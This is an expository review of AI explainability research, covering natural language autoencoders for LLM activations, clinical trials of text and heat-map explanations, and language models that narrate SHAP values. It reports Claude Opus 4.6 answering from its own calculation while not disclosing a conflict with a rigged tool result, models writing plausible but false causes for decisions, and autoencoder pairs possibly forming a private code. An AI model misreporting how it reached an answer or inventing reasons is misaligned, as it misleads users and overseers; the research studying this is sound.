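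An oracle asked whether a model thinks the user is Russian could guess "yes" from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no question. Their method uses two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both models together to bring the recreated activation as close as possible to the original.

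They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average error is 0.3 and the average distance from the mean is 1, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

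A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true. The two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information was probably in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

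*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) is more sceptical. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained, pairs trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. The French test might not detect this, because a false statement could still serve as a signal after translation. The result shows why reconstruction is not enough as a check, but it doesn't show that the pairs trained on Claude also develop false wording.

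Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other checks. The easiest was to compare the descriptions with the text the model had been reading. The descriptions often contained false claims, and further training did not make these less frequent. When the text was about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

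They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about somebody who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's own activation. The next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, but this is better evidence than a plausible description because the edit changed what the model did.

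The researchers also compared the descriptions with an attribution graph. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and the graph showed the same, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 already active by then. A user who read the answer would naturally have assumed that it came from the tool.

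### Contents and causes

These checks mostly concern what an activation contains. People who ask for an explanation want to know why the model gave its answer, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the descriptions with a hint test. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether it had caused the mistake. Another language model then read a description of the activation at that square and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer.

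The descriptions became more useful for this during the first 100 rounds of training, then stopped improving. Several changes that helped on other tests did not help here. One was a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text. When the researchers used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

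Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. Such descriptions can therefore contain information that is missing from the model's answer to a direct question.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the descriptions on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma read a piece of computer code and gave the wrong range for its numerical output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

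They collected many such edits, only some of which changed the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the effect of each edit from the original conversation, alone or with one of three tools: an oracle, an autoencoder's descriptions, or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions. They sometimes supplied a useful clue, but at other times they missed the relevant information or misled Claude.

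The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the thing an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that actually changed the behaviour. The reader had to infer the cause from seeing both in the same description. So although these descriptions are written in fluent sentences, they are mostly implicit explanations.

This result is consistent with the success with secret words. An activation may contain a secret word, but the effect of renaming a parameter depends on what the model would do with a different input. The researchers add that people with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens, which is a more direct test than any description.

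They then trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour. Each model was given one of its own conversations and asked, as a yes-or-no question, whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. Although the training did not include planted hints, it also made models considerably better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. Training them to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour gave weaker and more mixed results.

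## X-ray advice with text, a heat map or both

A sentence can name what a program found in an image, and a heat map can show which part of the image mattered. Researchers have therefore built systems that give both and tested whether doctors then make better use of the program's advice.

### The first model that justified and pointed

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built the first model that could explain its answers with both text and a heat map. The model either named the activity in an everyday photograph, such as mowing a lawn, or answered a question about it. When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a photograph of a hot dog, it answered no. Its text mentioned the hot dog and its toppings, and its heat map highlighted the hot dog.

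The model learned to give reasons from about 69,000 sentences that people wrote. For the activities, annotators saw a photograph with the correct answer and completed a sentence that began "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". For the questions, they also wrote the words that would follow "because", according to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), a shorter early version of the paper. The sentences therefore explain why the correct answer is correct, but not how a model might reach it.

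Nobody taught the model where to point. It produced its answer and explanation in three steps:

1. One part of the model predicted the answer, using an attention map, a grid of weights over the regions of the image.
2. A second part took the image, the question and the predicted answer, and calculated a new attention map with 14 by 14 cells. This was the map that users saw.
3. The second part averaged the image's features using the new weights, and wrote a sentence from the result.

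The second map improved during training because a sentence about a hot dog is easier to write from the part of the photograph that shows the hot dog. People also outlined the evidence in some photographs, but the researchers used these outlines only for testing.

The model wrote the sentence from the regions that the map favoured, so the two were closely linked. They were less closely linked to the answer. Park and colleagues compared both maps with the human outlines, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For activities, the map in the explanation scored 0.39 and the map behind the answer scored 0.01. They count this as a success, which it is if the aim is to point where a person would. But maps with such different scores must highlight different regions, so users saw a map that was closer to the human outlines than the one that had helped to produce the answer.

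The explanations were also consistent with the model's wrong answers. In one case, the model wrongly answered "vacuuming", highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner, and mentioned that object in the sentence.

In a further test, people guessed whether the model had answered correctly. For activities, they were right 51.5% of the time without an explanation, 76.5% with sentences from a version that could not point, and 80.5% with a sentence and a map. For questions, the figures were 57.5%, 61.5% and 70.0%. These people saw the correct answer but not the model's. Somebody who knows that a photograph shows gardening can easily tell that the model got it wrong if its explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner. A doctor doesn't know the correct diagnosis in advance, so a consistent explanation of a wrong one could make the error harder to spot.

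### One X-ray program in four versions

In *Fool Me Once?*, Maxime Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students each examine 80 chest X-rays with advice from a program. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a text explanation for 20 and with both for 20. It named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present.

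The researchers chose the X-rays so that the advice was right 70% of the time. They told participants that the advice for each set of 20 came from a different AI model, but the same classifier had produced all of it.

This classifier, a neural network, reduced each X-ray to a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicted findings from it. A language component received the grid and the predicted finding, and wrote a text linking the two. It was trained on sentences from real radiology reports that connect a finding to its evidence. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which colours the regions that raised the classifier's score for the finding. If Grad-CAM used the same grid, as it normally would, each cell of the heat map was about 5 centimetres wide on a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide.

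The text and the heat map both started from the same classifier, but they could disagree because the language component did not use the heat map. The language component also started from the predicted finding, so when the classifier predicted pneumonia, the text supported that finding whether or not the patient had it.

### Good and poor explanations of right and wrong advice

Three experienced radiologists judged whether the advice was right. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the advice was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out things in the image that would be relevant to the suggested finding. Kayser and colleagues counted the upper half of the ratings as good explanations and the lower half as poor ones, which gives four combinations:

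| | Poor explanation | Good explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | **Revealing:** the program suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the weak explanation helps doctors notice the mistake | **Misleading:** the program suggests bleeding into the air sacs of the lung, and the good explanation leads doctors to agree |
| Right advice | **Confusing:** the program recognises that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the weak explanation puts doctors off | **Convincing:** the program recognises pneumonia and explains it well, and doctors agree |

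Wrong advice can come with a good explanation. For instance, bleeding and pneumonia can both cause white areas in the lungs, so a text can describe these areas accurately and still attribute them to the wrong disease.

Explanations help doctors when their quality matches the quality of the advice. If the advice is wrong, a poor explanation is useful because it gives doctors a reason to doubt the advice.

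### What the explanations did to accuracy

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions across all the X-rays, but differences appeared when the researchers analysed correct and incorrect advice separately.

When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both formats, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only heat maps. In the misleading cases, text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with the program than no explanation did.

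The same readiness to agree helped in the confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Text alone did 6.6 points better than heat maps and 5.7 points better than the combination. The text seems to have made people agree more often without helping them judge when they should. The paper calls the overreliance "severe", which is a strong word for the average effect, since participants agreed with the program 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% with the other explanations.

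When the explanation matched the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases, accuracy was highest with text and a heat map together. It was about 84% with both, 79% with heat maps alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. The combination's gain over no explanation was 6.3 points, although another passage gives what appears to be the same gain as 4.3. When the explanation did not match the advice, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination lowered it by 3.9, but the second drop was just short of statistical significance.

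With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, some effects were no longer significant, but the combination's advantage in the matching cases remained.

On average, participants ranked the text best (1.85 out of 4), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11), though slightly more people put the combination first (40.0%) than the text (38.9%). They thought the version with heat maps was on average 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both had given equally accurate advice.

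### Why both formats together might help

Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the cues from the text and the heat map. If the text describes the base of the left lung but the heat map is red over the right lung, they can't both show the evidence for the finding, and a careful reader will look again. A reader with only the text can't make this comparison.

A poor heat map may also be easier to recognise than a poor sentence. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated worse heat maps as more useful. A red patch outside the lungs immediately looks wrong, while a sentence in the style of a radiology report usually sounds reasonable. The ratings for the combination did not show this pattern, so it is unclear whether the maps helped in this way when shown with text. Extra time is an unlikely explanation, since participants spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with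 text and 43.1 with both.

Part of the advantage could come from how the researchers sorted the cases. The radiologists rated the texts, maps and combinations separately, so an X-ray could count as matching for one format but not another. The comparison between formats therefore involves partly different X-rays. The statistical analysis allowed for some X-rays being harder than others, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

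A doctor also can't use the program only for matching cases, because that would require knowing whether the advice is right. Overall, no format was clearly best, and that result is more relevant to a hospital choosing one. But the researchers deliberately included a wide range of good and poor explanations. Wrong advice normally tends to come with poorer explanations, so matching cases would probably be more common in a hospital than in the trial. The combination might do better there than the overall result suggests.

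### Correct about the patient

The radiologists compared the explanations with the X-rays, not with the classifier's calculations. Kayser and colleagues state that this kind of correctness differs from faithfulness, which they did not measure.

If the classifier had reacted to a hospital's metal marker, a text about a real white patch would still get a high rating, while a heat map that faithfully showed the marker's influence would get a low one. The trial can therefore show whether explanations helped people judge the advice, but not whether they accurately described how the program reached it.

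This problem is hard to avoid when a language component is trained on radiology reports, because the reports give radiologists' reasons. *WeNLEX* (2026) points out that using such training to explain a finished classifier would require written examples for its wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and which predictions are wrong differs between classifiers. Its method uses as few as five explanations from clinicians per diagnosis to keep the text plausible, and separately aims to make it faithful to the classifier. Text produced this way could be tested on doctors in the same four versions.

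The choice of participants and the length of the study also limit how far the results apply. Kayser and colleagues wanted people who could read a chest X-ray but were not specialist radiologists, because they have the most to gain from advice. They recruited volunteers, mainly through mailing lists and networks in the UK and Romania, and selected them with a quiz on three X-rays. The study took about an hour, so it can't show whether doctors would learn to distrust the text after using it for months.

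### A trial in which text helped radiologists

A later trial, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites it as evidence that explanations written by a language model improve diagnosis in radiology. In the trial, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans.

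One group had no AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
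|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Truss and colleagues refer to the comparison with no AI, but that 12.2-point gain includes the benefit of receiving a diagnosis at all, so it does not measure the effect of explaining the diagnosis. The comparison with a single diagnosis, which gives a gain of 7.2 points, is better for that purpose. However, both outputs in that comparison contained text. The single-diagnosis output averaged about 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, while the step-by-step output averaged about 189 words.

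GPT-4 was also right in one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were correct 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, but the reasoning had no significant effect. They argue that this comparison excludes the cases in which the AI's help mattered most. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, the results still favoured the reasoning. The reasoning probably did help, but perhaps by less than 7.2 points.

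They attribute the gain to radiologists spotting errors more easily. The table's last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses equally often whether they saw the reasoning or a single diagnosis. The reasoning made more difference when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. According to Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists then followed the advice 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% when they saw a single diagnosis. These are Kayser's confusing cases, in which text alone also did best.

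In Spitzer's trial, the step-by-step outputs never combined a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, the kind of case in which text did the most harm in Kayser's trial. The researchers expected this because they had designed the prompt to produce reasoning that leads to the diagnosis. The other two outputs sometimes did combine them, and radiologists then followed the wrong diagnosis 63.3% of the time with the list of five and 25.0% of the time with a single diagnosis. The two trials therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In both, text made doctors more willing to accept right advice with a flawed explanation, but Spitzer's trial could not test how they respond to correct step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis.

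### Lay people, students and doctors

The readers also differed, since Spitzer's were practising radiologists and Kayser's included students. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how much expertise matters in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). They asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with help from an AI that classified 10 of them correctly. The AI gave its prediction alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar photographs, or text written by a language model.

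| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Text | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Text helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. It still gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was usually right. If people had responded the same way to a less accurate AI, text would have done worse than the prediction alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. This estimate counts every mistake equally, though missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a mole.

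As in Kayser's trial, the language model wrote text to support a prediction that another model had already made. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. This is a warning sign for melanoma, so a lay reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin condition themselves. Wrong suggestions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, with or without text. The researchers attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and the lead author says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

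But without AI, the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. They had little accuracy to lose, so wrong advice may have had a small effect partly because the task was difficult. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more convincing, because the students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. Text was also the least helpful format for the doctors. It raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, 8.1 fewer than the prediction alone, but this difference was not significant.

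The timing of the advice may matter as well. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Among doctors who saw the AI's suggestion first, a larger share were right only when the AI was right. The increase was greatest with text, at 19 percentage points. Kayser's participants saw the advice together with the X-ray, which could have made them more likely to accept it.

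Two other trials from 2026 found that text can do harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly raise it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model that cited sources. When they judged that a source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, compared with 92%). These differences may partly arise because physicians who already believe an answer are more likely to find that a source supports it.

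### Words and marked regions for skin cancer

Most of these trials tested text without a picture. Trials of melanoma programs that combine named features with marked regions have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the program more, but their accuracy did not improve. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found that accuracy rose from 79.9% with the program's prediction alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

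There is clearer evidence that doctors like the combination. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians. They rated a box around the relevant region with a written report higher than the other explanations on understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. The survey also included false diagnoses, which half of the participants trusted across all the formats.

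## Language models that put charts into words

The texts in these trials were mostly about the patient. A language model can also describe an existing explanation, by turning the numbers or chart from an attribution method into prose. If the prose states a reason, it makes an implicit explanation explicit, and that reason can be false even when the chart is correct.

When lenders turn feature contributions into reasons for a refusal letter, they can use a fixed phrase for each feature, which limits what the letter can contain. A language model isn't restricted to fixed phrases, so it can add causes and advice that nobody calculated.

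### Starting from numbers, a picture or the model

XAIstories, the system in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), puts finished explanations into words. It turns SHAP values into SHAPstories and counterfactual explanations into CFstories.

*LangXAI* (Nguyen, Clement and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model that can process images and so work from the picture. The model may misread a colour or the length of a bar.

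Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a system that people can question, which they describe in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. One part interprets the question, another constructs the explanation needed to answer it, and a third provides the chat window. The refused loan applicant might ask such a system what the score would have been without the missed payments. If the system can rerun the bank's model, it can calculate the answer, 640, but if it has only the list of contributions, its answer would be a guess. The drawback, as Truss and colleagues point out, is that users need to know what to ask.

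The developers mostly measured whether people liked the results. More than 90% of a general audience found SHAPstories convincing, and 73% of healthcare workers said they would use TalkToModel over existing systems. The measure for LangXAI was BERTScore, which compares a text's wording with that of a reference text. These findings concern plausibility or ease of use, but Truss and colleagues also credit TalkToModel with improving people's performance on tasks.

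### Seven charts with and without text

Truss and colleagues tested how such texts affect people's opinion of a model. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everybody saw the same seven charts twice, once alone and once with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. The charts covered subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards, and came from five kinds of explanation method, including SHAP, LIME and heat maps.

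GPT-5.6 Sol received each chart as a picture, along with a description of the model and its task. The researchers told it to cover six points: what the AI does, what type of chart this is, how to read it, what it shows in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical use.

After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, "I understand how the model works" and one about trust in the model's prediction. With the text, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Both averages rose for all seven charts, and the gains were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools. An earlier run with 63 people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar results.

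The averages don't show how much participants' ratings varied. About 56% of participants rated their understanding higher with the text, 19% rated it the same and 26% rated it lower.

The result for trust is also less certain than the one for understanding. In the first round, when each person had seen either charts alone or charts with text, the gain from adding text was still 0.35 for understanding but only 0.10 for trust, which could easily be chance. This comparison uses half the data, so it does not rule out a real effect on trust. But the main evidence for higher trust comes from people who saw both versions and could tell what the researchers had added.

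Participants may not have read much of the text. The text about the circuit board was about 200 words long, which takes most people the better part of a minute to read. Half of the participants left that page in under 15 seconds, including time spent on the ratings, which was slightly faster than without the text. Yet perceived understanding rose most for this chart out of all seven, by 0.53 points. In the earlier run, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, so reading times vary a great deal between samples.

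The same text correctly warned that the heat map shows where the model detected a fault but not why. A reader who understood this would have had little reason to agree more strongly with the statement "I understand how the model works".

The text also ended by saying that heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in another study, a reason for trust that the chart does not contain. Three of the seven texts included performance figures, not all of them favorable. Without those three texts, the gains were 0.33 for understanding and 0.22 for trust, so the performance figures explain little of the overall effect.

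### From understanding to trust

Truss and colleagues also examined whether the texts raised trust by making people feel that they understood more. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the total effect on trust into a part that runs through understanding and a remainder:

total effect = a × b + c′

The first number, a, is the text's effect on perceived understanding, 0.351 points. The second, b, comes from comparing participants. Those whose understanding rating rose by one point more than others' tended to raise their trust rating by 0.682 points more. The product of a and b is 0.239. The total effect was 0.255, which leaves 0.016 for c′, too little to distinguish from zero.

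The researchers controlled only when people saw the text, not how much their understanding rose, so b is a correlation. The texts may have raised trust almost entirely by improving understanding, as the result suggests. But some participants may have liked the fluent style and raised both ratings for that reason, and others may have come to trust the model first and then felt that they understood it. The calculation could give the same result in all of these cases.

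Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not establish a cause. They also say that text that sounds logical may create an illusion of understanding, like the one that faded when readers of a coloured loan table had to write down how the model worked.

The larger gap is that the study measured understanding only with ratings, not with a test of what the charts showed. Truss and colleagues leave tests of comprehension, error detection and reliance to future work. Participants also did not have to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the study cannot show whether the extra trust was justified. This omission is serious because text made clinicians in some of the trials more willing to accept wrong advice.

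The study also does not show whether readers would notice a mistake in the text. Before the experiment, the researchers had six language models write about all seven charts and chose the one with the fewest errors. They showed readers its texts unedited and did not plant any mistakes.

### The refused loan in words

The refused applicant's contributions were −55 for low income, −75 for missed payments and −20 for a short credit history. A faithful text could read: "Compared with an applicant who has none of these problems, you lost the most points for missed payments (75), followed by low income (55) and a short credit history (20)." This text keeps the sign, order and size of the contributions and names the reference case.

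There are many ways to get this wrong:

| Text | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Your short credit history helped you a little." | Wrong sign: the contribution was −20 |
| "The main reason was your low income." | Wrong order: missed payments come first |
| "Your missed payments cost you slightly more points than your short credit history." | Wrong size: 75 is nearly four times 20 |
| "Your missed payments counted most because they show that you manage money badly." | Added cause: the numbers contain nothing about managing money |
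| "Without the missed payments, you would have scored 625, and we would still have refused the loan." | Wrong forecast: the formula gives 640 |

The formula only subtracts points, and the language model has no evidence of why. The added cause is perhaps the hardest to object to, because it sounds reasonable and somebody at the bank may even have had it in mind when choosing the formula. MYCIN could not justify its rules, but a language model will give a reason whether or not it is the right one.

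Developers often want these additions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate the scores in prose, from narratives, which connect features to the decision through causes and effects. The sentence with the three point totals is a description. It is safe, but the applicant still has to do much the same work as with the list.

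### Checking the text against the numbers

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic check for texts about SHAP values:

1. A language model receives a table of the most important features and writes the text.
2. A second language model reads the text without seeing the table. For each feature, it records the rank, sign and value that the text gives, and any assumption about why the feature mattered.
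3. A program compares the ranks, signs and values with the table.

Each of the three gets its own score:

accuracy = (stated items that match the table) / (all stated items)

"Value" here means the feature's own value, such as a loan term of 48 months, not its contribution. Suppose a text about the refused loan puts low income first, missed payments second and short credit history third, and correctly states that all three lowered the score. Its sign accuracy is 3/3, but its rank accuracy is only 1/3, because one swap puts two features in the wrong place. The check does not cover the size of contributions, so a text could describe all three as tiny and still get full marks.

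To test the check, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the contributions in 60 tables before a language model wrote about them, so that the texts would not match the original tables. The check flagged all 60 texts. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that people had written from correct tables. Seven of those eight were wrong or ambiguous, and one was a false alarm. The human-written texts had a sign accuracy of about 97%, slightly below the 98% to 99% for GPT-4o.

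Van den Bulck and colleagues ran a similar check in October 2026. Five language models described 400 unfavourable decisions on loans, promotions, school classes and law school admissions, and named the three most important features of each.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
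| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

At these rates, with three features per text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives about four wrong signs in every 100 texts, and GPT-4o mini gives more than 80. Stronger models than these five already existed, so the best available systems probably make fewer mistakes. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data might see many more mistakes.

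The check also makes mistakes. The researchers reviewed 100 of its readings by hand and found 94 completely correct. Only one of the six errors concerned a sign, so the check is accurate enough to tell these models apart.

### Errors that sound right

In 86% of the cases with a wrong sign, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, for example, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, as did having no checking account. Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini described them that way every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got such cases right 80% to 94% of the time.

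When none of the three features supported the decision, some models invented a reason, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also changed the facts. It told employees with outside job offers that they had received few, and that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had found the same tendency by reversing the signs in the tables. The language models then had to explain, for instance, why scoring goals made a football team less likely to have the man of the match. For 15% to 31% of the features, depending on the model, they wrote the original sign instead of the reversed one. With normal tables, they got the sign wrong less than 4% of the time.

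This tendency defeats one of the main purposes of an explanation. If a credit model has learned something absurd, a chart of its contributions would show it, and an auditor could ask why. A language model that corrects the absurdity while putting the chart into words gives a sensible but false description of the credit model.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. Women were about twice as likely as men to have this much experience. GPT-4o mini therefore correctly described whether the most important feature counted for or against the employee in only 37% of texts for women, compared with 70% for men. Hiding the employees' sex from the language model would not fix this, because the error depends on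 their experience.

Even true statements can put a group at a disadvantage when space is limited. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of rejected law school applicants, its texts to 38% of non-white applicants included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. The texts were limited to 250 words, and those with the disclaimer mentioned fewer than half as many of the applicant's other features as those without it.

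### Rewriting until the check passes

The check can also help to correct a text before anybody reads it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) sent the detected errors back to the language model for a rewrite. The check flagged 30 of the 100 original texts. In the best set-up, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, six were still wrong after one rewrite and three after two. When five language models read each text and decided by majority vote what it stated, only one text was still wrong.

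The texts became less accurate when He and Martens added another language model to suggest ways to make them flow better. Readers would probably have preferred the smoother texts, but 25 or 28 of the 100, depending on the set-up, were still wrong after two rewrites. The added model sometimes suggested grouping similar features together, which broke the order of importance, or reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense.

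Vague wording also caused errors. If a text calls one feature's effect "slight" and the next one's "minor", the check can't reliably determine which mattered more. When He and Martens allowed up to nine rewrites, the remaining errors were mainly cases where the check ranked such features wrongly. The better texts stated which feature came second and which came third, and that would help human readers too.

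### Added causes and untested advice

No amount of rewriting removes an added cause if the check ignores it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to assess these additions with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a sentence is to a language model:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the next word or piece of a word. If every probability is 1/50, the perplexity is 50. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so a high perplexity might be a sign of an unreasonable claim.

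This worked on sentences that the researchers had made unreasonable by hand, where perplexity rose in 42 of 47 cases. It failed on texts about the tables with reversed signs. For two of the four language models, perplexity fell, probably because their texts justified the strange numbers in natural-sounding language.

A better measure of this kind would still test only whether a cause is reasonable in general, but the applicant needs to know whether it affected this decision. The measure could even score plausible falsehoods above the true explanation, since they are more reasonable than what the model did.

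An explanation can get a perfect score and still make claims that the score doesn't check. In one text from Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained a refused German loan and got every value, sign and rank right. It also wrote that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and had raised concerns about repayment. The SHAP values show that the balance counted against the applicant, but not that it raised concerns about repayment.

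The text then advised the applicant to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months than 48. The credit model had put the applicant's risk at 70%, and the bank refused anyone at 25% or above. The researchers had told the language model to include advice, but had given it only contributions, averages and the prediction, which don't show whether an 18-month loan would have brought the risk below 25%. The applicant could follow the advice and be refused again. To avoid this, the lender could first run the credit model with the shorter loan and give the language model the result.
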